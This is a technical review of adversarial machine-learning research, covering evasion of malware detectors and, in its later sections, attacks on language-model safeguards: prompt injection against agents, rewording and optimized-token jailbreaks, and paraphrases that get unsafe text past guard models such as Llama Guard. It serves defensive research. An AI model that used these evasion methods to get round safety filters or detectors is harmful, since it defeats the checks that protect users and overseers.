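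Counting these failures can lower published success rates. AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN with 84% of the apps in one data set, but Scano and colleagues reduced that figure to 48% by multiplying it by the share of apps that still worked. The 48% is an estimate, because the calculation assumes that broken apps evade detection as often as working ones.

### How far the requirement protects the defender

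Requiring edited malware to still work helps a defender only as much as it makes attacks succeed less often with real programs than on feature vectors. A study that stays in feature space can't measure this difference. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked eight Android detectors, including one against which earlier attacks had succeeded less than 17% of the time. Their attack succeeded against it 94.56% of the time with no limit on the number of changed features. However, they built no apps and assumed that an approximate inverse of the feature mapping would supply working ones, which is a large assumption given what happened to the 2020 attack.

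Scano and colleagues compared planned feature changes with actual ones and found that the difference depended heavily on how the apps were edited. The 2020 attack was meant to change an average of 5.0 features to evade DREBIN but changed 20.7, because the copied code brought in extra features that the plan hadn't included. The apps grew by about 24%. With their own, finer edits, Scano and colleagues had to change an average of 1.0 feature to evade DREBIN and 6.2 to evade Sec-SVM, the same as in a simulated feature-space attack with no side effects. The apps grew by 0.17%, and nearly all of them still worked. The side effects in the 2020 attack therefore came mostly from its way of editing apps, and defenders can't count on them.

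The same is true of the restriction to additions. If attackers really could only add features, a defender could use a monotonic classifier, whose score h never falls when a feature value rises. Every edit, side effects included, would then satisfy

h(x + δ + η) ≥ h(x)

and no detected malware could ever evade detection. Incer and colleagues tested this idea on Windows malware in 2018, but the classifier had many false positives and its detection rate was 13% lower on average. The guarantee also disappears once an attacker can hide features as well as add them. Scano and colleagues did both, so the addition-only rule had been a convenience for researchers more than a limit on attackers.

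The requirement to preserve behavior ruled out many of the edited apps in earlier studies, but enough working edits remained for Scano and colleagues to evade every detector they tried. The attack was less successful against about 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27% of them flagged the original malware. Replacing the digital signature alone reduced this to 22%, and the full attack reduced it to 13%, or about nine scanners.

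Defenders can also harden a detector by training it on attack examples. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports that, for each of three attacks, retraining DREBIN on apps the attack had actually edited made it highly robust to that attack, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary apps. But resistance to a known attack is the easiest kind to achieve, and DREBIN had already withstood one of the three attacks 65% of the time without retraining.

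Cortellazzi and colleagues examined hardening in their extended version, and a related paper, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024), examines what makes it succeed. Bostani and colleagues found that training on realizable examples, those that correspond to working apps, helps preserve accuracy on ordinary apps, but whether it improves robustness depends on the type of classifier, the features and the proportion of attack examples in the training data. A linear model such as DREBIN, for instance, has little flexibility and may lose its earlier adjustments when it trains on new examples. They also recommend measuring how much a detector improves over its starting point, since a high final score may have little to do with the training.

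## Whether training on feature-space attacks protects against real ones

Hardening a detector takes many attack examples, and real ones are slow to make. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that an attack that edits Windows malware and checks in a sandbox that the malware still works took 45.3 seconds per example on average, while a feature-space attack took 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, making 1,500 examples takes about 19 hours with the first attack and about 3 seconds with the second. The gap was smaller for text and network traffic, where realistic examples took roughly four to eight times as long as unrealistic ones. Someone also has to design a real attack for each kind of object, whereas standard software libraries include feature-space attacks that work on any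 list of numbers.

Feature-space attacks also suit the mathematics of training. In adversarial training, a common form of hardening, the defender looks for the classifier parameters θ that

minimize the average, over the training examples, of max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here L measures how wrong the classifier is about an example whose correct label is y, and Δ is the set of perturbations the imagined attacker may use. The inner maximization is a feature-space attack, and the outer minimization adjusts the classifier to withstand it. If the defender replaced x + δ with the features of a real edited object, φ(T(z)), the search for the worst case would usually have no gradient to follow.

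Δ may not match what real attackers can do. It may contain vectors that no working malware has, so the detector learns to resist attacks that nobody can carry out. It may also leave out vectors that real edits can produce.

### Four PDF detectors

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested how much this matters for four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of the four use a file's structure. SL2013 records which of 6,087 structural paths a file contains, where a path is a chain of references from the document's root to one of its objects. Hidost, a later version, merges paths with similar meanings, leaving 961 features. The other two detectors are variants of PDFRate and use 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and counts of certain keywords. PDFRate-R keeps these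 features as numbers, while PDFRate-B reduces each to yes or no.

The real attack in the study inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, keeps the most promising versions and uses a sandbox to confirm that they still misbehave. The feature-space attack changes only the vector. It looks for the x′ that minimizes

h(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

The first term is the detector's score. The second penalizes the attacker for moving away from the original vector x, with weight λ.

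Tong and colleagues hardened each detector in rounds. In each round, they attacked the detector, added the successful evasions to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrained it. They then ran the real attack on 100 malicious files held out of training. The table shows the percentage of these files for which the attack failed. Its fourth column is for a refinement described below.

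| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space training | Feature-space training, conserved features fixed | Training on the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

The value of feature-space training depended heavily on what the detector measured. It helped the two structural detectors a great deal, but the real attack still succeeded on 30 to 38 of 100 files. For PDFRate-R, it worked at least as well as training on the real attack, though the difference between 96% and 100% is only four of the 100 test files. PDFRate-B resisted the attack without any hardening. This surprised the researchers, because it differs from the very vulnerable PDFRate-R only in how it records the same features.

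Training on feature-space attacks also made the detectors worse at classifying ordinary files. The hardened Hidost and PDFRate-R caught noticeably less malware when the threshold allowed false alarms on no more than about 1% of harmless files, which is the range that matters most in practice. Training on the real attack reduced detection little or not at all.

### Conserved features

According to Tong and colleagues, the shortfall arises because a feature-space attack can change features without preserving what the malware has to do. In the earlier example with four features, an unrestricted attack produces the vector (0, 0, 1, 0). Training on that vector teaches the detector to flag it, but no working version of this malware has it. Some harmless files might, and the detector would now flag those too.

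Their remedy was to find the conserved features and prevent the simulated attacker from changing them. If S is the set of conserved features, the attack minimizes the same quantity as before, but with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

To find S, they deleted the objects in malicious files one at a time and ran what was left in the sandbox. If the malicious behavior disappeared, the deleted object's path was a candidate. They then replaced each candidate object with one from a harmless file, and if the behavior was still missing, they counted the path as conserved for that file. Some paths were conserved in only some files, so they dropped any path that was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in. This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. Some of these features concern scripts that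 run when the document opens, while others, such as the path to the list of pages, are present in ordinary documents.

That last group is the reason statistics alone don't find conserved features. A statistical method picks out whatever distinguishes the malicious files in a data set from the harmless ones. Often this is something the attacker didn't bother to do, such as fill in the author name, and could easily do. A feature that harmless files share may have no statistical value, even though the malware may stop working without it. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to reduce SL2013 to its 8 most useful features, only 3 of them were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. The method's selection didn't include all 8 conserved features until they let it keep 510.

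Conserved features alone are not enough for a detector, though. A version of SL2013 that used only those 8 features withstood the real attack every time, but at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. The features were much more useful as a constraint on the simulated attacker. When it could not change them, SL2013's robustness rose from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%, and much of the loss in performance on ordinary files disappeared.

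The choice of S can matter a lot. An expert asked to name features that malicious PDFs need would probably think of JavaScript, so the researchers also tried fixing only the conserved features that involve JavaScript. SL2013 then reached 100%, better than with the full set, but Hidost reached only 53%, worse than with no fixed features. They leave open how sensitive the method is to small changes in S.

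### Attacks that the detector never met

Where it is practical, training on the real attack looks like the safer choice as long as the attacker doesn't change methods. When Tong and colleagues tried five other attacks on the hardened detectors, those trained on the original real attack often failed badly. One of the five only adds features taken from harmless files. Against it, most of these detectors had 0% robustness, while the detectors trained in feature space with conserved features fixed had 100% in every case.

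That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not build the files for this attack. They assumed that an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a PDF, but Scano and colleagues' experience with Android apps suggests that even additions can stop a file from working. Another of the five attacks produced real files by exploiting a flaw in how PDFRate extracts its features. It always defeated a detector that used only conserved features, and it cut the robustness of the version of PDFRate-R trained on real attacks to 30%. The version trained in feature space stayed at 100%, and PDFRate-B trained with conserved features fixed was 98% robust.

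A likely reason is that a detector can learn to recognize the evasions that a particular attack produces without becoming harder to fool in general. A feature-space search is not tied to particular tools, so it trains the detector against many kinds of changes. It remains puzzling, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, that holding conserved features fixed still helped against attacks that got around those features. Their results also come from only one file format and one retraining method.

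### Three domains compared

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question about text classifiers, detectors of botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers under someone's remote control) and detectors of Windows malware. They hardened one version of each with unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, and another with the same number of realistic ones. They then attacked both versions with realistic examples. The table shows the share of these attack examples that the classifier got right.

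| Classifier | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris data | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut data | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Text, Tweet Offensive data | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes data | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Only the malware experiment tested whether feature-space training protects against attacks with real, working objects, and it found almost no protection. Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic and partial protection for text, but those experiments made different comparisons. In the text experiments, the unrealistic attack changes single letters and the realistic one replaces words with synonyms. Both edit actual text, so this compares clumsy edits with careful ones and has little to do with feature space. (A spelling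 checker caught 87.4% of the successful letter changes and 7.3% of the successful synonym changes.) In the botnet experiments, both attacks change feature vectors. The realistic one follows rules about how the features of network traffic relate to each other, but the study did not send any real traffic.

Dyrmishi and colleagues raised the number of unrealistic malware examples used in training from 1,500 to 6,000, but robustness did not improve. They also tried a feature-space attack that respected known rules about Windows program files. All its examples satisfied the rules, but they evidently did not imitate what an attacker does. The detector trained on them classified 75.8% of the real attack examples correctly, slightly less than a detector with no hardening.

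### Direction and size of the change

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the two kinds of attack move an example in feature space. For text, where the classifier has no list of chosen features, they used the vectors from its last hidden layer. If a is the change that an unrealistic attack makes to an example and b the change that a realistic attack makes to the same example, the cosine similarity

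cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Their measure of size, which they call aggressiveness, is the distance from the original example to the edited one, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest example that the classifier correctly places in the class the attacker is aiming for.

The average cosine similarity between real and feature-space changes was between 0.88 and 0.97 for text and botnet traffic, but 0.39 for malware. Real edits to malware were also much larger, with an average aggressiveness of 42.26 compared with 0.02 or less for the feature-space attacks, so they moved about two thousand times as far. The malware detector was therefore trained on changes that were far smaller than the real ones and went in a different direction.

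Side-effect features can cause such a gap. The 2020 Android attack had 5.0 planned changes and 20.7 actual ones. If the actual changes included every planned change and the rest were side effects, the cosine similarity between the planned and the actual change would be about √(5.0/20.7), or 0.49, and the actual change would be about twice as long as the planned one. Finer edits with no side effects would raise the similarity to 1.

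The direction and size of the changes don't fully explain how much protection training gave. The unrealistic text examples closely matched the realistic ones on both measures, yet training on them gave only partial protection. On two of the three botnet data sets, the realistic changes were about four times as large as the unrealistic ones, yet protection was complete. Dyrmishi and colleagues offer two further explanations. The synonym changes spread over a wider region of the text classifier's internal space than the letter changes, so training on letter changes left parts of that region uncovered. Both botnet attacks depended mostly on one feature, the number of bytes sent through a certain port, so training a detector to resist changes to that feature protected it against both. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and three domains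 are too few to test them.

The same account may explain why feature-space training did better with PDFs than with Windows malware. In Tong and colleagues' PDF study, the simulated attacker tried to look as harmless as possible instead of stopping just past the threshold, so it probably moved much further in feature space.

### Newer malware defenses

The number of simulated changes also mattered in Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's 2025 test of eight Android detectors. When the attack could change at most 10 features, it got past each of the five detectors without adversarial training more than 90% of the time, but past a detector trained on a mixture of feature-space attacks only 23.3% of the time. Against that trained detector, the attack's success rate rose to 65.2% with a limit of 50 changes and 96.6% with no limit. The trained detector also flagged 9.6% of harmless apps, compared with 3.1%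 for the same kind of network without adversarial training. So the training mostly raised the number of changes an attacker needs, and the 2020 Android study had found that number to be a poor measure of effort.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) proposed a guarantee that doesn't depend on how much the attacker changes a program. They started with the set M of edits that an attacker can make to a Windows program and chose features that no edit in M can lower. For example, the number of sections qualifies because an attacker without the source code can easily add sections but can't easily remove any. The proportion of a certain byte does not qualify, because adding other bytes lowers it. They combined these features with a monotonic classifier, the type that Incer and colleagues tested in 2018, so a flagged program stays flagged however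 many edits from M the attacker makes. The proof would not cover a new kind of edit that lowers one of the features.

With 40 hand-picked features, a monotonic neural network withstood all eight test attacks on 200 pieces of malware, but its AUC was 69.0%. (AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.) An ordinary network with the same features also withstood every attack, and its AUC was 89.9%. Unlike the monotonic network, it has no guarantee, and a stronger attack might defeat it, but in this test the guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy and no measurable gain in robustness. Most of the robustness came from the choice of features. On the much larger set of standard features, which attackers can both raise and lower, the monotonic network withstood only 71.5% of the attacks, fewer than the ordinary network's 82.0%.

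Gimenez and colleagues also built a detector called ERDALT, which uses 1,033 real attack examples to learn which combinations of features an attacker can't lower. If attackers swap one operating system call for an equivalent one, for example, the count of the original call falls but the sum of the two counts stays the same, so the detector can rely on the sum. ERDALT withstood 96.0% of attacks with an AUC of 93.0%, but it has no guarantee against edits missing from its examples. Ordinary adversarial training on the same examples was about as robust and reached an AUC of up to 97.6%. A detector made of many decision trees withstood all of these attacks, with an AUC of 95.2%, once every feature that any of the examples had lowered was removed.

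Tong and colleagues took a similar approach with conserved features. In both studies, a modest number of experiments on real files showed which feature changes were possible, and the defender could then do the rest in feature space.

### Text and language models

In text, the counterpart of a feature vector is an embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes from a word or passage. Like other feature-space training, training on perturbed embeddings saves time, because searching for harmful wordings during training is slow. *MixAT* (2025) cites a method that trains on optimized strings of real tokens and needs more than 100 hours of GPU time for a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on perturbed embeddings also shares the weakness of other feature-space training, since most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text.

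*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the two kinds of training directly. (Vorobeychik also worked on the PDF study.) Its detector protects AI agents (language models that use tools such as email or a web browser) from instructions that someone has planted in the material they read. The detector describes each sentence by its embedding and by how much removing the sentence changes the embedding of the whole text, including the user's request. A small classifier then decides whether to delete the sentence.

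They hardened this classifier either by perturbing the embeddings of malicious sentences or by having a language model paraphrase the sentences. The attacker in their test was another language model, which repeatedly reworded the planted instructions, using the result of each attempt as feedback. The table gives results on the AgentDojo benchmark for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

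| Detector | Weight of attack examples in training | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.8% | 52.5% |
| Not hardened | 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 1% | 49.4% | 4.2% |
| Paraphrases | 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 5% | 44.0% | 2.1% |
| Paraphrases | 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% |

Training on perturbed embeddings and training on paraphrases offered nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness, with paraphrases slightly ahead. So perturbed embeddings did protect against real rewording, even though they didn't have to correspond to real sentences. Most of the protection, however, came from the detector itself. Hardening roughly halved an attack success rate that was already low, and it lowered task completion by about eight points. Perturbed embeddings never brought the attack success rate to zero, even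 when they made up 40% of the training.

Task completion fell much further on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark. At a weight of 5%, agents protected by either hardened detector completed at most 7% of their tasks, because the detector deleted so much text that they needed. The AgentDyn results are also noisy, since agents with the unhardened detector completed fewer tasks both when the researchers lowered its threshold and when they raised it, although a higher threshold deletes less. This detector also relies on planted instructions standing out from the text around them, whereas a content filter often has to judge whether a user's request is dangerous with nothing to compare it to.

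Other studies perturb the embeddings of the language model that answers, so that it learns to refuse. The simulated attacker looks for the perturbation δ that most increases

log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

and training then pushes this quantity down. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that such training does not require the perturbed request to keep its meaning. The model should not give a harmful answer whatever input draws it out.

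*MixAT* tested how well this carries over to real text. The table shows its results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks that succeeded. The fourth gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in the full test worked. The last gives results for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | One-step rewording | Repeated rewording | Optimized string of tokens | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
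|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewordings | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings of rewordings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training on perturbed embeddings worked best against optimized strings, the attack it most resembles, since both use the model's gradient to find weak points near the original request. Training on rewordings worked better against rewording attacks and worse against optimized strings. The contrast was sharper with another model, Llama3-8B. Training it on perturbed embeddings cut the success rate of optimized strings from 47.5% to 7.5%, but the success rate of repeated rewording rose from 67.5% to 70%. An attacker needs only one method that works, so either kind of training alone left both models highly vulnerable. Adding the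 perturbations to reworded requests removed most of this weakness in Zephyr-7B, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound on a model's error under attacks on its real input and shows that the bound tightens as the perturbations in training grow. The proof is for simplified transformers with linear components. The result explains why training on perturbed embeddings can help against real adversarial prompts, but not why it helps so little against some kinds of rewording.

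Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures. Even hardened models may answer a harmful request rewritten in the past tense or translated into another language. Such a request is ordinary language that lies far from anything in the training set, not an input finely tuned to the model's weaknesses. They therefore separate two sources of error. One is failing to find the worst perturbation near a training example, which current methods handle fairly well. The other is having too few examples, which leaves whole regions of natural language with none nearby. Stronger perturbations around the same examples do little to fix this second problem.

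Their solution was to generate more starting points with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it a harmful answer and had it generate requests that might plausibly have led to that answer. For each type of harm they generated 1,000 requests, kept the 16 that worked best and applied embedding perturbations to those. They report substantially better robustness than with earlier methods. They also prove that if the loss never exceeds M and the generated requests differ from real ones by at most ε on average, measured as a distance between probability distributions, then the risk estimated from the generated requests is within 2Mε of the true risk. But nobody knows how to measure ε for everything people might write, so the bound can show what a better generator would achieve but can't certify any particular model.

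There is less evidence about guard models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers related systems that also score text, such as those that rank search results or rate a chatbot's answers. It notes that researchers rarely check whether hardening against one attack protects against others, and that earlier work had not tried the standard gradient-based perturbations of embeddings on these systems. *DARWIN* (2026) hardens a guard model with real text instead. It disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the disguise as a sign of harm.

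## What it means for edited text to keep its meaning

Researchers can run an edited program and compare its behavior with the original's. Text can't be run, so researchers who study reworded text need another way to check whether an edit kept the meaning. In the notation for problem-space attacks, the tests they choose form the set Υ. They choose different tests but all call the edits that pass "semantics-preserving", although an edit can pass one test and fail another.

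### Three senses of the same meaning

In the reader test, as we can call it, people judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Their answers can depend heavily on how strictly they interpret the question. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) compare two algebra questions that ask for the value of p, one with 24 = 2p and the other with 24 = 3p. The questions look very similar, differing by only one character, but the answers are 12 and 8. Liang and colleagues therefore require equivalence. Each question must follow logically from the other, and the new one must add no information, omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same correct answer.

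The label test checks whether both texts belong in the same class, which for a content filter means that both are harmful or both are harmless under the filter's rules. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) explains why text needs this separate test when images usually don't. A picture of a panda with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a panda, but adding the word "not" to a review can reverse its verdict. An edit can also change the correct label without changing the meaning. If the task is to sort passages into modern and early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this.

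Suppose y(x) is the correct label for a text x, and R(x) is what a particular recipient, human or machine, does after reading it. For an edited text x′, the label test requires y(x′) = y(x), and the effect test requires R(x′) to serve the sender as well as R(x) did. The effect test comes closest to the requirement that malware still run, but a text's effect can vary far more between recipients than a program's behavior does between computers of the same type.

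A few harmless edits show how the tests come apart:

| Edit | Reader test | Label test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typo in a message about when to meet | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the typo is in the time |
| "Poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy" | Doubtful | Unclear whether the review is still negative | Some readers will be puzzled |
| A recipe translated from English into Turkish | Passes for someone who reads both languages | Passes | Passes only if the cook reads Turkish |
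| A shopping list in private shorthand | Passes only for someone with the key | Passes, but nobody can check without the key | Passes only if the shopper has the key |
| A request to summarize a novel, first for a book club and then for a graded essay | The question is the same, but the message as a whole is not | Fails if a school's filter blocks help with graded work | Passes, since the summary is the same |

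Typos are the least controversial case. *HotFlip* (2017) presented an early attack that changed single characters, and had people label texts before and after such changes. Their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%, although all the altered texts had fooled the classifier. The paper warned that swapping whole words is much more likely to change the meaning.

The shorthand list and the novel are harder to judge because the answer depends on facts outside the text. Without the key, the list fails the reader test completely, but the person it was written for can still use it. In the request about the novel, only the stated purpose changes. Whether that should change the label depends on the filter's rules.

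Someone trying to evade a filter needs an edited text that has the desired effect and still deserves the label "harmful". If the text no longer deserves that label, the filter is right to let it through, so a study that doesn't check whether the label still applies may count harmless texts as successful attacks. Whether an ordinary reader would recognize it as the same text matters only if such a reader will see it. A study that requires such recognition for every edit may therefore exclude edits that a real attacker could use.

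### Asking people about synonym swaps

For several years, most research on edited text used classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. A typical attack replaced words with near-synonyms until the classifier changed its verdict. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, complained that researchers had no shared definition of success, so nobody could tell whether a new attack was better or just had looser rules. They proposed that a successful edit must fool the classifier and also satisfy constraints of up to four kinds:

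- **Semantics:** the edited text keeps the original meaning.
- **Grammaticality:** the edit introduces no grammatical errors.
- **Overlap:** the edited text stays close to the original, character by character.
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader would not suspect that anyone had altered the text.

The semantics and non-suspicion constraints correspond to preserved semantics and plausibility in the definition of problem-space attacks that malware researchers published the same year. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker's situation. For instance, people who download an illegal copy of a document may know that someone altered it to get past a filter and not mind, as long as they can read it.

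Morris and colleagues then checked whether two well-known attacks kept the meaning, as their developers had claimed. Ten paid judges saw each pair of texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how much they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). This wording mattered because people who are asked how similar two passages are tend to give high ratings to passages that share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. The two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required to pass.

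They then tightened the higher-scoring attack's limits on how much words and sentences could differ from the originals, using further surveys to find limits that matched human judgment, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained for each task. The last two rows are for tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the judges did not rate those edits.

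| Texts | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the limits on meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed only the limit on word similarity, the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points. Like the Android attacks whose reported successes included broken apps, the original attacks succeeded mostly through edits that had not clearly kept the text's meaning.

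The figures of 5% to 15% may understate how many texts have an evasive rewording, because the attack could only swap single words and the limits rely on automatic similarity scores, which can reject edits that people would accept. The judges also often disagreed. On average, only five or six of the ten chose the most common rating for a pair. Some of the edits that passed the limits were trivial. In one film review, changing "film" to "films" turned a negative verdict positive.

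Other surveys applied the label test directly. Xu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of edited reviews and concluded that attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, in which case the classifier's new verdict is correct. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts, some of them altered by one of nine attacks. The participants gave about 28% of the altered reviews the wrong label, but they also mislabeled about 11% of the unaltered ones, so the edits may account for only 17 points of the 28. (The synonym swaps that served as realistic examples in Dyrmishi's earlier hardening experiments may have had the same flaw.)

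For two of the nine attacks, people labelled the altered reviews correctly 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. For four others, they were right more than 84% of the time, not significantly different from their accuracy on unaltered reviews. One of those four was the attack whose edits Morris and colleagues' judges had scored 3.28. Its edits therefore usually passed the label test, even though people were unsure whether they passed the reader test.

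These results date from when attacks replaced words one at a time and often produced awkward sentences. Language models can now rewrite whole passages fluently. Morris and colleagues left open how well classifiers would withstand paraphrases that strictly kept the meaning.

### Six guard models and ordinary paraphrases

In November 2025, Pinneri and Louizos reported how guard models respond to paraphrases of a language model's answers. They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a data set about hate speech. The same model then paraphrased its answers and judged whether each paraphrase meant the same as the original. Pinneri and Louizos discarded the paraphrases it rejected.

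Each guard scored every answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. The main measure was the label flip rate:

LFR = the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets a different verdict from the original

Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for answers that the guard had first scored as confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) or confidently safe (0.75 to 1).

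| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips are unsurprising for ambiguous answers, whose scores start near the threshold. Rewording hardly ever made a guard reject an answer that it had scored as clearly safe. Evasion requires the opposite flip, from unsafe to safe, and at least one paraphrase got through for 36% to 75% of the answers that a guard had scored as clearly unsafe.

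Because one flip in a set is enough, the label flip rate can be high even when each paraphrase rarely succeeds. If an answer has n paraphrases and each one independently has a probability q of changing the verdict, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With ten paraphrases and q = 5%, this is about 40%. That figure matters for an attacker who can try many wordings, while the 5% is closer to the rate for someone who just happens to choose different words. The experiment also reworded the model's answers, which an attacker doesn't write.

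The groups are also defined by the guard's first score, not by whether the answer was harmful, so a flip corrects the guard's mistake if that score was wrong. The confidently unsafe groups may have been small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but several of the rates match fractions with small denominators, such as 5/14 for 35.71% and 7/18 for 38.9%.

It is uncertain how many of the paraphrases kept their meaning. A model checked them, and Pinneri and Louizos tested that model on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, 64% of the pairs it labeled equivalent were also equivalent according to the human ratings. Accepting only its most confident labels raised this to about 92%, but missed more than 93% of the pairs that were equivalent by those ratings. The model probably did better on the paraphrases, since most of the test pairs were not equivalent.

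In a further test with unusual styles, the larger Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The second sentence allows authorized people in, so it may deserve a somewhat different score. But the guard also gave 0.88 to a version of the first sentence in pirate talk, and a change in meaning can't explain that increase because only the style changed.

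### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give all the paraphrases in a set the same score. The training needs no human labels. It calculates one target score p̂ for each set of n paraphrases and adjusts the guard to minimize

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the guard's score for paraphrase i. The guard is at its best when every paraphrase gets the target score, so a lot depends on how the target is chosen.

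Suppose that five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.99. Their mean is 0.508, just above the threshold, so a guard trained toward the mean would learn to label all five safe, including the three it had blocked, whether or not it was right to block them. In the experiments, using the mean often produced the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores upward, and a guard that labels everything safe never flips. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell.

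Pinneri and Louizos's alternative accounts for how the scores are spread. It converts each score p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and checks which side has the longer tail. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 in the example. If a few look much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

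With this target, the label flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, averaged over the three groups and the six guards. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, improved for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth. But a guard can give consistent labels that are wrong. Both versions of ShieldGemma still got only about 49% of the benchmark right.

The average also makes the gain look larger than it was, because it gives each group equal weight, whatever its size, and training can move answers from one group to another. A separate experiment in the paper used temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident scores, which divides the log odds by a constant. This can move a score toward 0.5 but never across it, so no verdict changes. The average flip rate still fell from 36.1% to 21.1%, only because answers moved between groups.

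Dividing the answers only at the decision threshold avoids this problem:

| Guard model | First verdict unsafe: before training | After | First verdict safe: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
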